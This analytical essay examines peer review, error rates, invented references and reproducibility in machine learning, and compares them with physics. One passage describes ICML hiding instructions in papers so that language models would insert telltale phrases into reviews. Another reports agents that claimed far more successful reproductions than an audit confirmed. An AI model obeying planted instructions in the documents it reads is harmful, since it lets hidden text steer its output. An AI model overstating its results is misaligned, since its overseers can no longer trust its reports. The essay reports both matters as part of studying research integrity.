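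The number of reviewers has grown about as fast as the number of submissions. ICML had 3,931 reviewers and area chairs (who supervise the reviewers) in 2020, or one for every 1.3 submissions. In 2026 it had 19,614, again one for every 1.3. AAAI's committee tripled to 28,000 while its submissions doubled. Who does the reviewing has probably changed more. ICML 2026 required qualified authors to review other people's submissions, and Verma writes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work.

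Some authors add to the reviewing load without helping to review. ICLR, another large conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. It rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers.

Several conferences now limit how many papers one person can submit. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) describes how AAAI, CVPR and others reject the excess papers in order of submission number. A student can have their only paper rejected because a prolific co-author has reached the limit.

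arXiv, the website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, introduced a limit of its own on 1 October 2026. Nobody can now submit more than two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap and explains that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The site's main AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, while the other categories roughly doubled, as 闻 (2026) reports. Papers that arXiv's moderators reject still count towards the limit.

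Submissions still rose after the cap was introduced. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too little to judge the rule, and the rise might have been steeper without it. But a cap of two can reduce the total only if many of the papers come from people who submit more than two. The cap also applies only to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

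### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them.

These disagreement rates look low because both committees rejected most papers. If each had accepted 23% at random, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35%, of the papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not hugely. Reviewers agree much more about which papers to reject than about which to accept. In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (11.5% of the total) were rejected by the other, while only about 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other.

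The committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. Their disagreements aren't necessarily errors, since two committees may both see that a paper is correct but differ about whether it is interesting. But reviewers aren't obviously good at predicting interest. When Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often researchers had cited the papers accepted in 2014, they found no correlation with the reviewers' scores.

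### What reviewers find

Experimenters measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in papers. The best-known tests come from medicine. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the British Medical Journal, who noticed two on average. Ten years later Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 per paper, and training them made little difference.

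Individual reviewers in these tests caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. A panel should do better. If four reviewers each independently find 30% of the errors, together they will find 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The true figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, and a reviewer who finds a mistake still has to persuade the others that it matters.

There is less evidence from machine learning, and it is worse. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That flaw may have been unusually hard to spot, so 1 in 79 is not a general detection rate. But reviewers are unlikely to catch some of the field's most damaging errors. ICML expects them to read the body of a paper, but not necessarily the appendices or other supplementary material. Data leakage often shows up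 only in the code, which a reviewer following these instructions may never open.

Language models could help here, since they don't get bored. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert errors into ICML 2025 papers, each invalidating a main claim, and produced 713 test cases. Five models were then asked to locate the faulty passage. The best, GPT 5, included it among its first three guesses 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. At least nine of every ten guesses must be wrong or redundant, so a person still has to check them all. These results date from late 2025, and current models may well do better.

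Finding errors is a different skill from deciding what to publish. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The researchers hadn't told the models how selective to be, which must partly explain the high acceptance rates.

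AAAI used GPT-5 more cautiously in a pilot that began in 2025. Each of 22,977 papers submitted to its 2026 conference got one AI review alongside at least two human ones. About half of the committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI reviews had found problems people would have missed. Only about one in seven said the AI review had changed their own evaluation, and other respondents complained that it made too much of minor issues. The survey recorded opinions, so we can't learn from it how many of the extra problems were real.

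### Banning language models at ICML

Many reviewers already use language models, whether or not the rules allow it. ICML 2026 tested two policies. One banned the models from every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the stricter policy and left 15,191 under the looser one.

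Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates between the two rules. Papers scored an average of 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, and the conference accepted 27.0% and 26.5% of them, respectively. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser rule.

The ban didn't work very well. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under it admitted using a language model. The true share could be higher, because the organisers left out reviewers they had already caught and others may not have wanted to confess. ICML caught some offenders by hiding text in the papers that instructed language models to put two odd phrases into the review. Of the reviewers it caught this way, 398 had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions.

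The experiment compared two rules, so it is weaker evidence of how using a language model changes a review. One part assigned individual reviewers to the rules at random and compared their scores for the same papers. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −0.07 to 0.07 points. What this implies about using a model depends on how many reviewers the ban influenced. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the randomised reviewers behaved the same way, using a model changed a score by at most about 0.1 points on average. But software that detects AI-written text found a gap of only 13 percentage points between the randomised groups. If that gap is accurate, the average effect on the reviewers who changed their behaviour could be as large as half a point.

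Scores are also a poor guide to whether reviewers found the mistakes, and Kim and colleagues didn't plant any to test this. Reviewers could miss the same two thirds of the errors under both rules and still produce these average scores.

### Asking authors about their own papers

An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tried checking the authors instead of the text. According to TMLR, which published the account on 16 September 2026, he took ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and asked to talk with their authors. Most of the authors could not answer his questions, some of which were basic.

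The editor was Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that he eventually spoke to authors from seven of the papers. Three couldn't answer basic questions, for instance about the problem they had studied or their notation. Another three could explain the main idea but struggled with technical details. Only one answered everything, and even that paper had a major error in one of its main results, which Shah had found and the author admitted.

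Shah picked the ten papers informally from ones TMLR was about to reject, so we can't use them to judge its typical submission. But that group is large, since TMLR now rejects about 53% of its submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023. Over the past year, its total submissions tripled and its single-author submissions rose thirteenfold.

Some authors don't seem to have read what they submit. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 papers on arXiv that contain blanks or describe some of their results as placeholders. Several include a note to the author to replace the numbers with real measurements before submission. He points out that such notes don't prove that anyone meant to deceive or that AI wrote the papers. arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence, such as invented references, that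 nobody checked an AI's output.

Reviewers have always relied on authors to check their own work first. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that this check disappears when a researcher's AI agents produce results faster than the researcher can read them, and that no number of reviewers can replace it. Their own agents produced in a few weeks what they think would take them months to review.

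Shah's interviews took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, far too long for a journal to do them routinely. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that an automated system will interview authors about some submissions from January 2027. In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about one of their own papers and one they had never seen. The system told the two apart with an AUC of 0.90, which still means misjudging about one genuine author in five.

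Whether this is good enough depends on whom TMLR interviews. Suppose the system also misses one in five authors who don't understand their papers. If it interviews 1,000 authors and 50 of them don't understand their papers, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190. If editors first pick out suspicious papers, and 500 of the 1,000 authors interviewed don't understand theirs, it will correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 100. TMLR plans to interview only some authors, which makes sense provided a person looks at each case before rejecting the paper.

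### Do physicists need referees?

A defender of machine learning could reply that physicists also read papers before any referee has approved them. Physicists started arXiv in 1991, and mathematicians and computer scientists gradually followed (Lemire, 2026, *Research paper overload*). In much of physics, specialists have judged a paper long before the journal version appears. If physics is reliable anyway, journal referees can't be the main reason, and the failings of conference review may matter less than what readers do with a paper afterwards.

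In July 2023, for example, a South Korean team posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound containing lead and copper, was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories started making it within days. By mid-August they had traced most of the apparent evidence to an impurity, copper sulphide, and few physicists still believed the claim. Nature's referees, by contrast, had approved the 2020 paper on superconductivity near room temperature, which stood for almost two years before the journal retracted it. The comparison is a little unfair to the referees, because LK-99 needed only common chemicals and a furnace, while the Nature claim involved pressures that few laboratories can produce.

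Readers can do better than referees, but only on papers they care enough to test. At CERN, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed has already been through months of criticism inside the collaboration by the time it reaches arXiv. A paper by three machine-learning researchers or a small condensed matter group has usually had no such check.

Readers also need a way to choose among the roughly 1,300 papers that arXiv now receives every day, and many look at which conference accepted a paper. This is a poor way to decide which results deserve a closer look if another committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers.

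### Which remedies have worked?

Checklists, the easiest remedy, can remind authors to report their random seeds or release their code, but they don't change what gets a paper accepted. *Throwback Thursday*, an essay on the researcher Colin Raffel's website, says that longer reviewer forms and checklists haven't significantly improved reviews in his experience, and won't until reviewers have better incentives. He would prefer the field to care less about acceptance, and has hired students who had no first-author papers. This is one person's impression, though he has often worked as a reviewer and area chair.

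TMLR goes further by removing the demand for novelty. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require convincing evidence for a paper's claims, and some readers who would be interested in the paper and could follow it. If the evidence falls short, authors can scale back their claims instead of running more experiments. The *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* also welcome reproducibility studies. Authors who write for TMLR therefore have less reason to seek another half a point on a benchmark.

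Reviewed papers get into TMLR more easily than into ICML. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, a personal audit of 4,865 submissions, found that TMLR rejected between 27% and 31% of them, depending on how long the decision took. The audit measures time from the third review, so it leaves out papers that editors turned down at once. ICML 2026 rejected or lost 73% of its submissions. TMLR authors can also now get some of the attention that a conference brings, since NeurIPS (2026) invited 64 TMLR papers to its December conference. But no study seems to have repeated the work in a sample of TMLR papers and compared the results with those for conference papers, so we don't know whether the claims in TMLR papers hold up more often.

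From January 2027, TMLR will expect submissions to be much more ambitious, because AI can do so much of the routine work. That may keep out trivial papers, but it could also bring back some of the pressure to impress. One of TMLR's suggestions would reduce that pressure. Researchers who use a language model to test a hypothesis could preregister their analysis and run it on the next model released. Because that model wouldn't exist yet, they couldn't keep adjusting their prompts until they got the answer they wanted. This is close to a blind analysis in particle physics.

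NeurIPS has tried to make room for other kinds of work. In 2026 it let authors choose a contribution type, including "Negative Results" and "Concept & Feasibility", the second for bold ideas that a single paper can't fully test (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers fill in the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently. However, both of these types require high significance and originality, and a negative-results paper has to help people understand the failure, so a plain report that a published method didn't work would probably not qualify. The types are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

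Few schemes reward people for checking papers. TMLR limits sole authors to two submissions a year but doubles the limit for active reviewers, which encourages people to review but not necessarily to review well. Rewarding criticism could also backfire. *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026) describes how someone can use AI to produce a plausible objection to a prominent paper, send it to the journal as a formal comment, and leave the original authors to check it. In one example, the critic finds a fault in code from a public repository without establishing that the paper's results came from that version. A conference that opened a track for refutations would need reviewers who could tell such objections from valid ones, and they would be as busy and as poorly rewarded as its current reviewers.

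## Whether machine learning has got worse, and how it compares with physics in numbers

No study seems to have used the same method to repeat random samples of old and new machine-learning experiments. Researchers have instead tracked things they can easily count across thousands of papers, such as links to code, mathematical errors, and references to papers that don't exist. These trends are mixed.

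### More papers share their code

Coakley and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published from 2014 to 2024. About 92% of them reported experiments. For each of these, the model answered questions such as whether the paper linked to code, used public data, or named the hardware. The researchers also labelled 160 papers by hand, and the model's answers about code and data mostly matched their labels.

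The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Coakley and colleagues then estimated how many papers other people could reproduce each year:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and open data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

The two fixed rates are the success rates from Gundersen's 2025 replication study. In 2014 the shares were 11% and 57%, which gives 28%. In 2024 they were 64% and 27%, which gives 64%.

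That estimate rests on 22 highly cited papers, none published after 2016. Putting the ends of the 95% intervals for the two rates into the formula gives a figure for 2024 anywhere from about 35% to 78%. A more basic problem is that the formula keeps both rates fixed, so the estimate changes only with how much authors share. If code released in 2024 worked less often than code released in 2014, the estimate wouldn't reflect it. The estimate would rise even if releasing code made no difference to reproducibility, because more papers now use public data.

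The formula also counts every paper with private data as a failure. These papers fell from 32% of the total to 9%, which accounts for part of the improvement. Without them, the estimate rises from about 42% to 70%. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain" and point out that the replication study did not test whether claims hold on new data.

The increase in sharing is much better established than the increase in reproducibility. Sharing also has practical value. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, needed the original code to find the leaks in the civil-war papers. But the conferences grew tenfold over the same decade, and by the same optimistic estimate, the number of experimental papers that nobody could reproduce rose from about 780 to about 4,000 a year. Readers may therefore come across more bad papers than before even if the proportion of bad papers has fallen.

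Company secrecy had not reversed the trend by 2024. Papers with at least one author from industry documented their experiments less fully than purely academic papers until 2017, and usually more fully from 2018. However, companies' share of papers has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and because companies choose what to publish, the papers they still submit may be the ones that reveal little to competitors.

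### Checklists came later

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022. Sharing was already rising before these changes. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast seven kinds of documentation spread at each of the five conferences before and after them. Of the 35 trends, 15 became steeper, slightly fewer than we would expect if the changes had no effect. At ICLR, the share of papers with code had been rising by almost five percentage points a year and then levelled off.

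Hardware reporting was the clearest exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that described the computers used grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 after it. This makes sense, because an author who is reminded to name the graphics card can do so in a minute, whereas cleaning up code for release takes days.

The comparison can't show that checklists are useless. When 90% of papers already use open data, that share can't rise much further, and the results cover only two years after ICML introduced its checklist. But checklists didn't start the move towards openness, so conferences deserve little credit for it.

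### A fall in 2025

More recent figures are less encouraging. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, searched for code in 55,377 papers from five conferences between 2021 and 2025. Three of these (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) were also in Coakley's study, and the other two (CVPR and ICCV) specialise in computer vision. They downloaded each linked repository and had a small language model check the contents, so a link to an empty page didn't count. By this test, about half of the 2024 papers at the three shared conferences had code. Coakley and colleagues, who counted any link, got 69% for the five conferences in their study. Links that lead nowhere probably explain some of the difference.

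Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. The previous edition is 2023 for ICCV, which meets every other year, and 2024 for the rest.

| Conference | Any code, previous edition | Any code, 2025 | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.3% | 38.7% |
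| ICCV | 48.0% | 41.0% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 53.0% | 53.0% | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| ICML | 44.1% | 44.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 51.0% | 49.3% | 47.2% | 36.4% |

Only the code for training models became less common everywhere. Code of any kind stayed about as common at ICLR and became very slightly more common at ICML. The decline in training code still matters, because a reader who has only the finished model and a test program can confirm the published score but can't check what the model learned from, or whether the test data got into its training.

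Part of the fall may be temporary, because many authors release their code late. The team seems to have collected its data around January 2026, a few weeks after NeurIPS 2025 and about three months after ICCV, so some of the missing code has probably appeared since. Those two conferences had by far the largest drops in training code, about 11 points each, while ICLR and ICML, which took place earlier in the year, lost one to three points. But late release can't explain the fall at CVPR, where the share of papers with any code peaked in 2022. The rapid growth in sharing seems to have stopped, but it is too early to say that sharing is in steady decline.

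### More mistakes per paper

The best evidence of decline comes from a study that applied the same test to papers from different years. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. Objective mistakes are errors with a definite right answer, such as a wrong formula, a sum that doesn't add up, or a sentence that contradicts a table. A first pass of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second pass removed false alarms.

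The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose at ICLR, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR, from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025. The NeurIPS increase is too large to be due to chance. The study's overall standard error implies a standard deviation of about two mistakes per paper, so with 100 papers a year the increase of 2.1 is about seven standard errors.

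The researchers reviewed 316 of the checker's findings by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in their own papers. They didn't report its precision by year, so it may raise more false alarms about recent papers. But to produce the whole NeurIPS increase, its precision would have had to drop from about 95% on the 2021 papers to 61% on the 2025 papers, which seems unlikely.

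Longer papers are a more plausible explanation. NeurIPS didn't require authors to put their appendices in the main file until 2024–25, so the later files had more pages that could contain mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Both the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially serious one still went up. However, authors may be fitting more formulas into those ten pages, in which case the error rate per formula could be unchanged.

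Most of the mistakes were small. Just over half were in mathematics, and many were slips in notation that a specialist would correct without noticing. The checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 31% of NeurIPS papers, 24% of ICLR papers and 36% of TMLR papers. But "serious" included any mistake likely to confuse a typical reader. For example, a 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The paper's method may still work despite this error.

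The researchers also told the checker not to comment on experimental design, so it would have missed most of the leaks and weak baselines that make a paper's main claim false. The count is good evidence that authors and reviewers now let more errors into published papers, but much weaker evidence that more main claims are wrong.

### References to papers that don't exist

When asked for a reference, language models sometimes make one up, with a believable title and real researchers' names. This kind of error hardly existed before 2023. For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built a program that looks up every reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. It counts a reference as an error only if the work doesn't exist or the list of authors is badly wrong, so it ignores slips such as a wrong year.

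In papers accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security, usually fewer than 1% of references failed this test. Yet about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two such references. Both figures can be true because each paper cites many others. If each of 50 references has a 0.7% chance of being invented, about 5% of papers will contain two or more. Some award-winning papers were affected.

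Other counts are lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, it found that 1.07% of the papers had invalid or invented references, with a rise of 80.9% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a similar rise at language-processing conferences. Russinovich and colleagues may have got a higher figure partly because they also counted references that gave the wrong authors for real papers.

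A person needs to check the results of automatic screening. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found that most references that looked suspicious were ordinary mistakes or acceptable variants. It also confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

NeurIPS responded to the discovery by saying that a paper's content is "not necessarily invalidated" by a wrong reference, since an author may simply have asked a language model to format a real one. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes this reply critically, but the reasoning is sound. An invented reference does show that nobody checked the bibliography, and in a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, 41.5% said they copied formatted references without checking them. It is reasonable to ask whether the same authors were equally careless with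 their experiments, but none of these audits can show that. The problem should at least be easy to fix, and Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired a company to look for invented references during review.

### What retractions measure

Retractions are the only measure of failure that anyone has counted the same way in computing and physics. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, studied nearly 42 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. Journals had retracted 34.0 of every 10,000 articles in electrical engineering and computer science, compared with 3.5 in physics. But Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sushree Namita Nag and others that put the retraction rate for AI and machine learning at 5 in 10,000, not far above the rate for physics.

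These rates disagree partly because they cover different papers. Zhou and colleagues counted journal articles across all of computing and electrical engineering, but most important machine-learning papers appear at conferences. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, included conference papers and found that, among papers from 2021, computer science had about 4.5 times the overall retraction rate. They warn that databases list conference papers inconsistently. A database that leaves out many sound ones will overstate the field's retraction rate.

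A large share of retractions in computing come from organised fraud. The most extreme case in Zhou and colleagues' data is human-computer interaction, where journals have retracted about 9% of all articles and 47% of those published in 2022. Almost 94% of the retracted papers involved fake peer review, in which somebody arranges for sham referees to approve a paper. Others come from paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles to people who need publications. A publisher that uncovers such a scheme may retract papers in bulk, as Hindawi did with thousands. These papers are worthless, but they have little to do with whether a typical NeurIPS paper is right.

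A field's retraction rate also depends on how willing its journals are to retract papers. Suppose 20% of papers in one field are wrong and journals retract 1 in 500 of those. The retraction rate is then 4 per 10,000 papers. If only 5% of papers in another field are wrong, but journals retract 1 in 20 of those, the rate is 25 per 10,000. The second field has about six times the retraction rate even though its papers are far more reliable.

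Machine-learning conferences probably retract few flawed papers, because they generally have nobody to withdraw a paper after accepting it. In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues list prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including one on privacy that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022. Such disputes don't count as retractions. Physicists also leave honest mistakes in print. The official average for the W boson's mass excludes CDF's value, but CDF's paper has not been retracted.

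Retraction rates are rising in almost every field. Venturini and colleagues found that the share of papers that journals eventually retract has doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. The doubling time was shortest in computer science and between four and seven years in many fields, including physics and astronomy. Better detection would produce the same pattern as more fraud, so the trend is poor evidence that either field's honest research has got worse.

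### Recalculating published physics

AI agents can now check some physics papers directly, at least those whose research was done entirely on a computer. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, used them to check 111 papers published between 2010 and 2024. All of the papers used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates how electrons behave in a material. For each paper, a new agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had two to four hours to redo the calculations from the paper's description.

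The agents' numbers came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims, and the typical difference was 0.9%. The agents confirmed the results at least qualitatively for about 91% of the papers. These rates exclude claims that an agent judged it lacked the time or tools to check.

The agents raised a substantive concern about the methods in 47 of the 111 papers (42%), without being asked to criticise them. One paper, on a single layer of tungsten disulphide, reported a gap of 0.571 electronvolts between two energy levels. The agent got 0.429, and experiments give 0.400 to 0.410. The agent's result for a closely related material agreed with the paper to within 2%, so its method probably didn't cause the discrepancy.

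Of the 88 concerns, 85 arose only after an agent had run a calculation. Reading alone led to concerns about just two papers. A referee who reads a paper without recalculating anything would presumably miss most of these problems too. By contrast, the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built found at least one mistake in 99% of machine-learning papers just by reading them. This is surely because their checker was searching for any slip, while the agents weren't searching for mistakes. Such percentages therefore mean little unless the reader knows what each program was instructed to do.

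The agents' concerns are also not confirmed errors. When agents on two separate machines examined the same 12 papers, they raised overlapping kinds of concern about seven, and for two of those the only overlap was trouble with the agents' own calculations. The rate also depended on the set-up, reaching 60% in a more controlled run of 50 papers. *RECLAIM* had agents reproduce machine-learning papers. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, while a separate audit confirmed 73 successes in 400 attempts. Agents are unreliable judges of their own work, and there is no obvious reason they would be better at it in physics.

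Huang also had agents study one paper in much more depth, a 2016 Nature Communications article which argued that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony could meet the industry's targets at lengths below 10 nanometres. The paper assumed that the transistor's contacts have no resistance. According to the agent, a 5-nanometre device would meet the target only if its contact resistance, in the usual units, were below 31. The lowest value achieved for a comparable contact is 123. The agent judged the claim for 7 nanometres robust and the one for 6 nanometres marginal. The paper's referees had raised 21 concerns, but not this one about contact resistance. Repeating the original calculation would only have confirmed the result, because the problem was in an assumption, just as rerunning a machine-learning experiment doesn't reveal that its baseline was weak.

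The nearest thing in machine learning is the public competition in which volunteers' agents tried to reproduce papers from ICML 2026.

| | Huang's physics check | ICML 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 111, all using one program | 2,226, on any topic at the conference |
| How papers got in | Open access, with Quantum ESPRESSO as the main tool | Participants chose them |
| Who did the work | One model with one set of instructions | 1,221 participants with their own agents |
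| Who gave the verdict | The agent that did the calculation | An automated judge that read the participants' records |
| Papers with a problem | 42% had a substantive concern about methods | 23% had a claim that came out false or contested |

A concern is easier to raise than a claim is to refute, because a doubtful method may still give the right answer, so the last row does not show that physics is worse. The incentives also differed. Huang's agents were told only to reproduce the papers, while the competition's organisers offered a $500 prize in computing credit for the best refutation or negative result (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Some of the problems found in the competition were of a kind that Huang's agents might also have caught. For example, Abid mentions a paper whose code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in its equations, and another in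 which meaningless filler symbols had distorted the scores.

Consulting authors can also change an audit's findings. When Dong and colleagues repeated some of their audits without the authors' explanations of what the code should do, their agent's judgments about which problems needed fixing changed. A comparison of two fields would have to consult authors in the same way in both.

### The comparison nobody has made

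No published study appears to have applied the same test to random samples of machine-learning and physics papers. The retraction counts come closest, but they cover whole fields and mostly measure fraud and policing. Huang's sample represents one method in one part of physics and includes no laboratory experiments. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams placed both fields on one chart, but they chose the positions by their own judgement.

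Some comparisons would be cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of checking references at about four cents a paper, so screening 10,000 physics papers would cost about $400. The GPT-5 checker used on NeurIPS papers could be run just as easily on physics papers. These tests would compare how carefully physicists and machine-learning researchers write, but wouldn't measure how often they are right.

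Testing the main claims would require far more work. Suppose 70% of claims in one field would hold up and 80% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to repeat about 290 papers from each field. AI agents already make this feasible for machine learning and for calculations like those Huang checked. It isn't feasible for nanowire experiments, where each sample can take months to make, and even less so for experiments that need a detector that took decades to build. Particle physics and condensed matter physics also differ so much that each would need its own set of papers.
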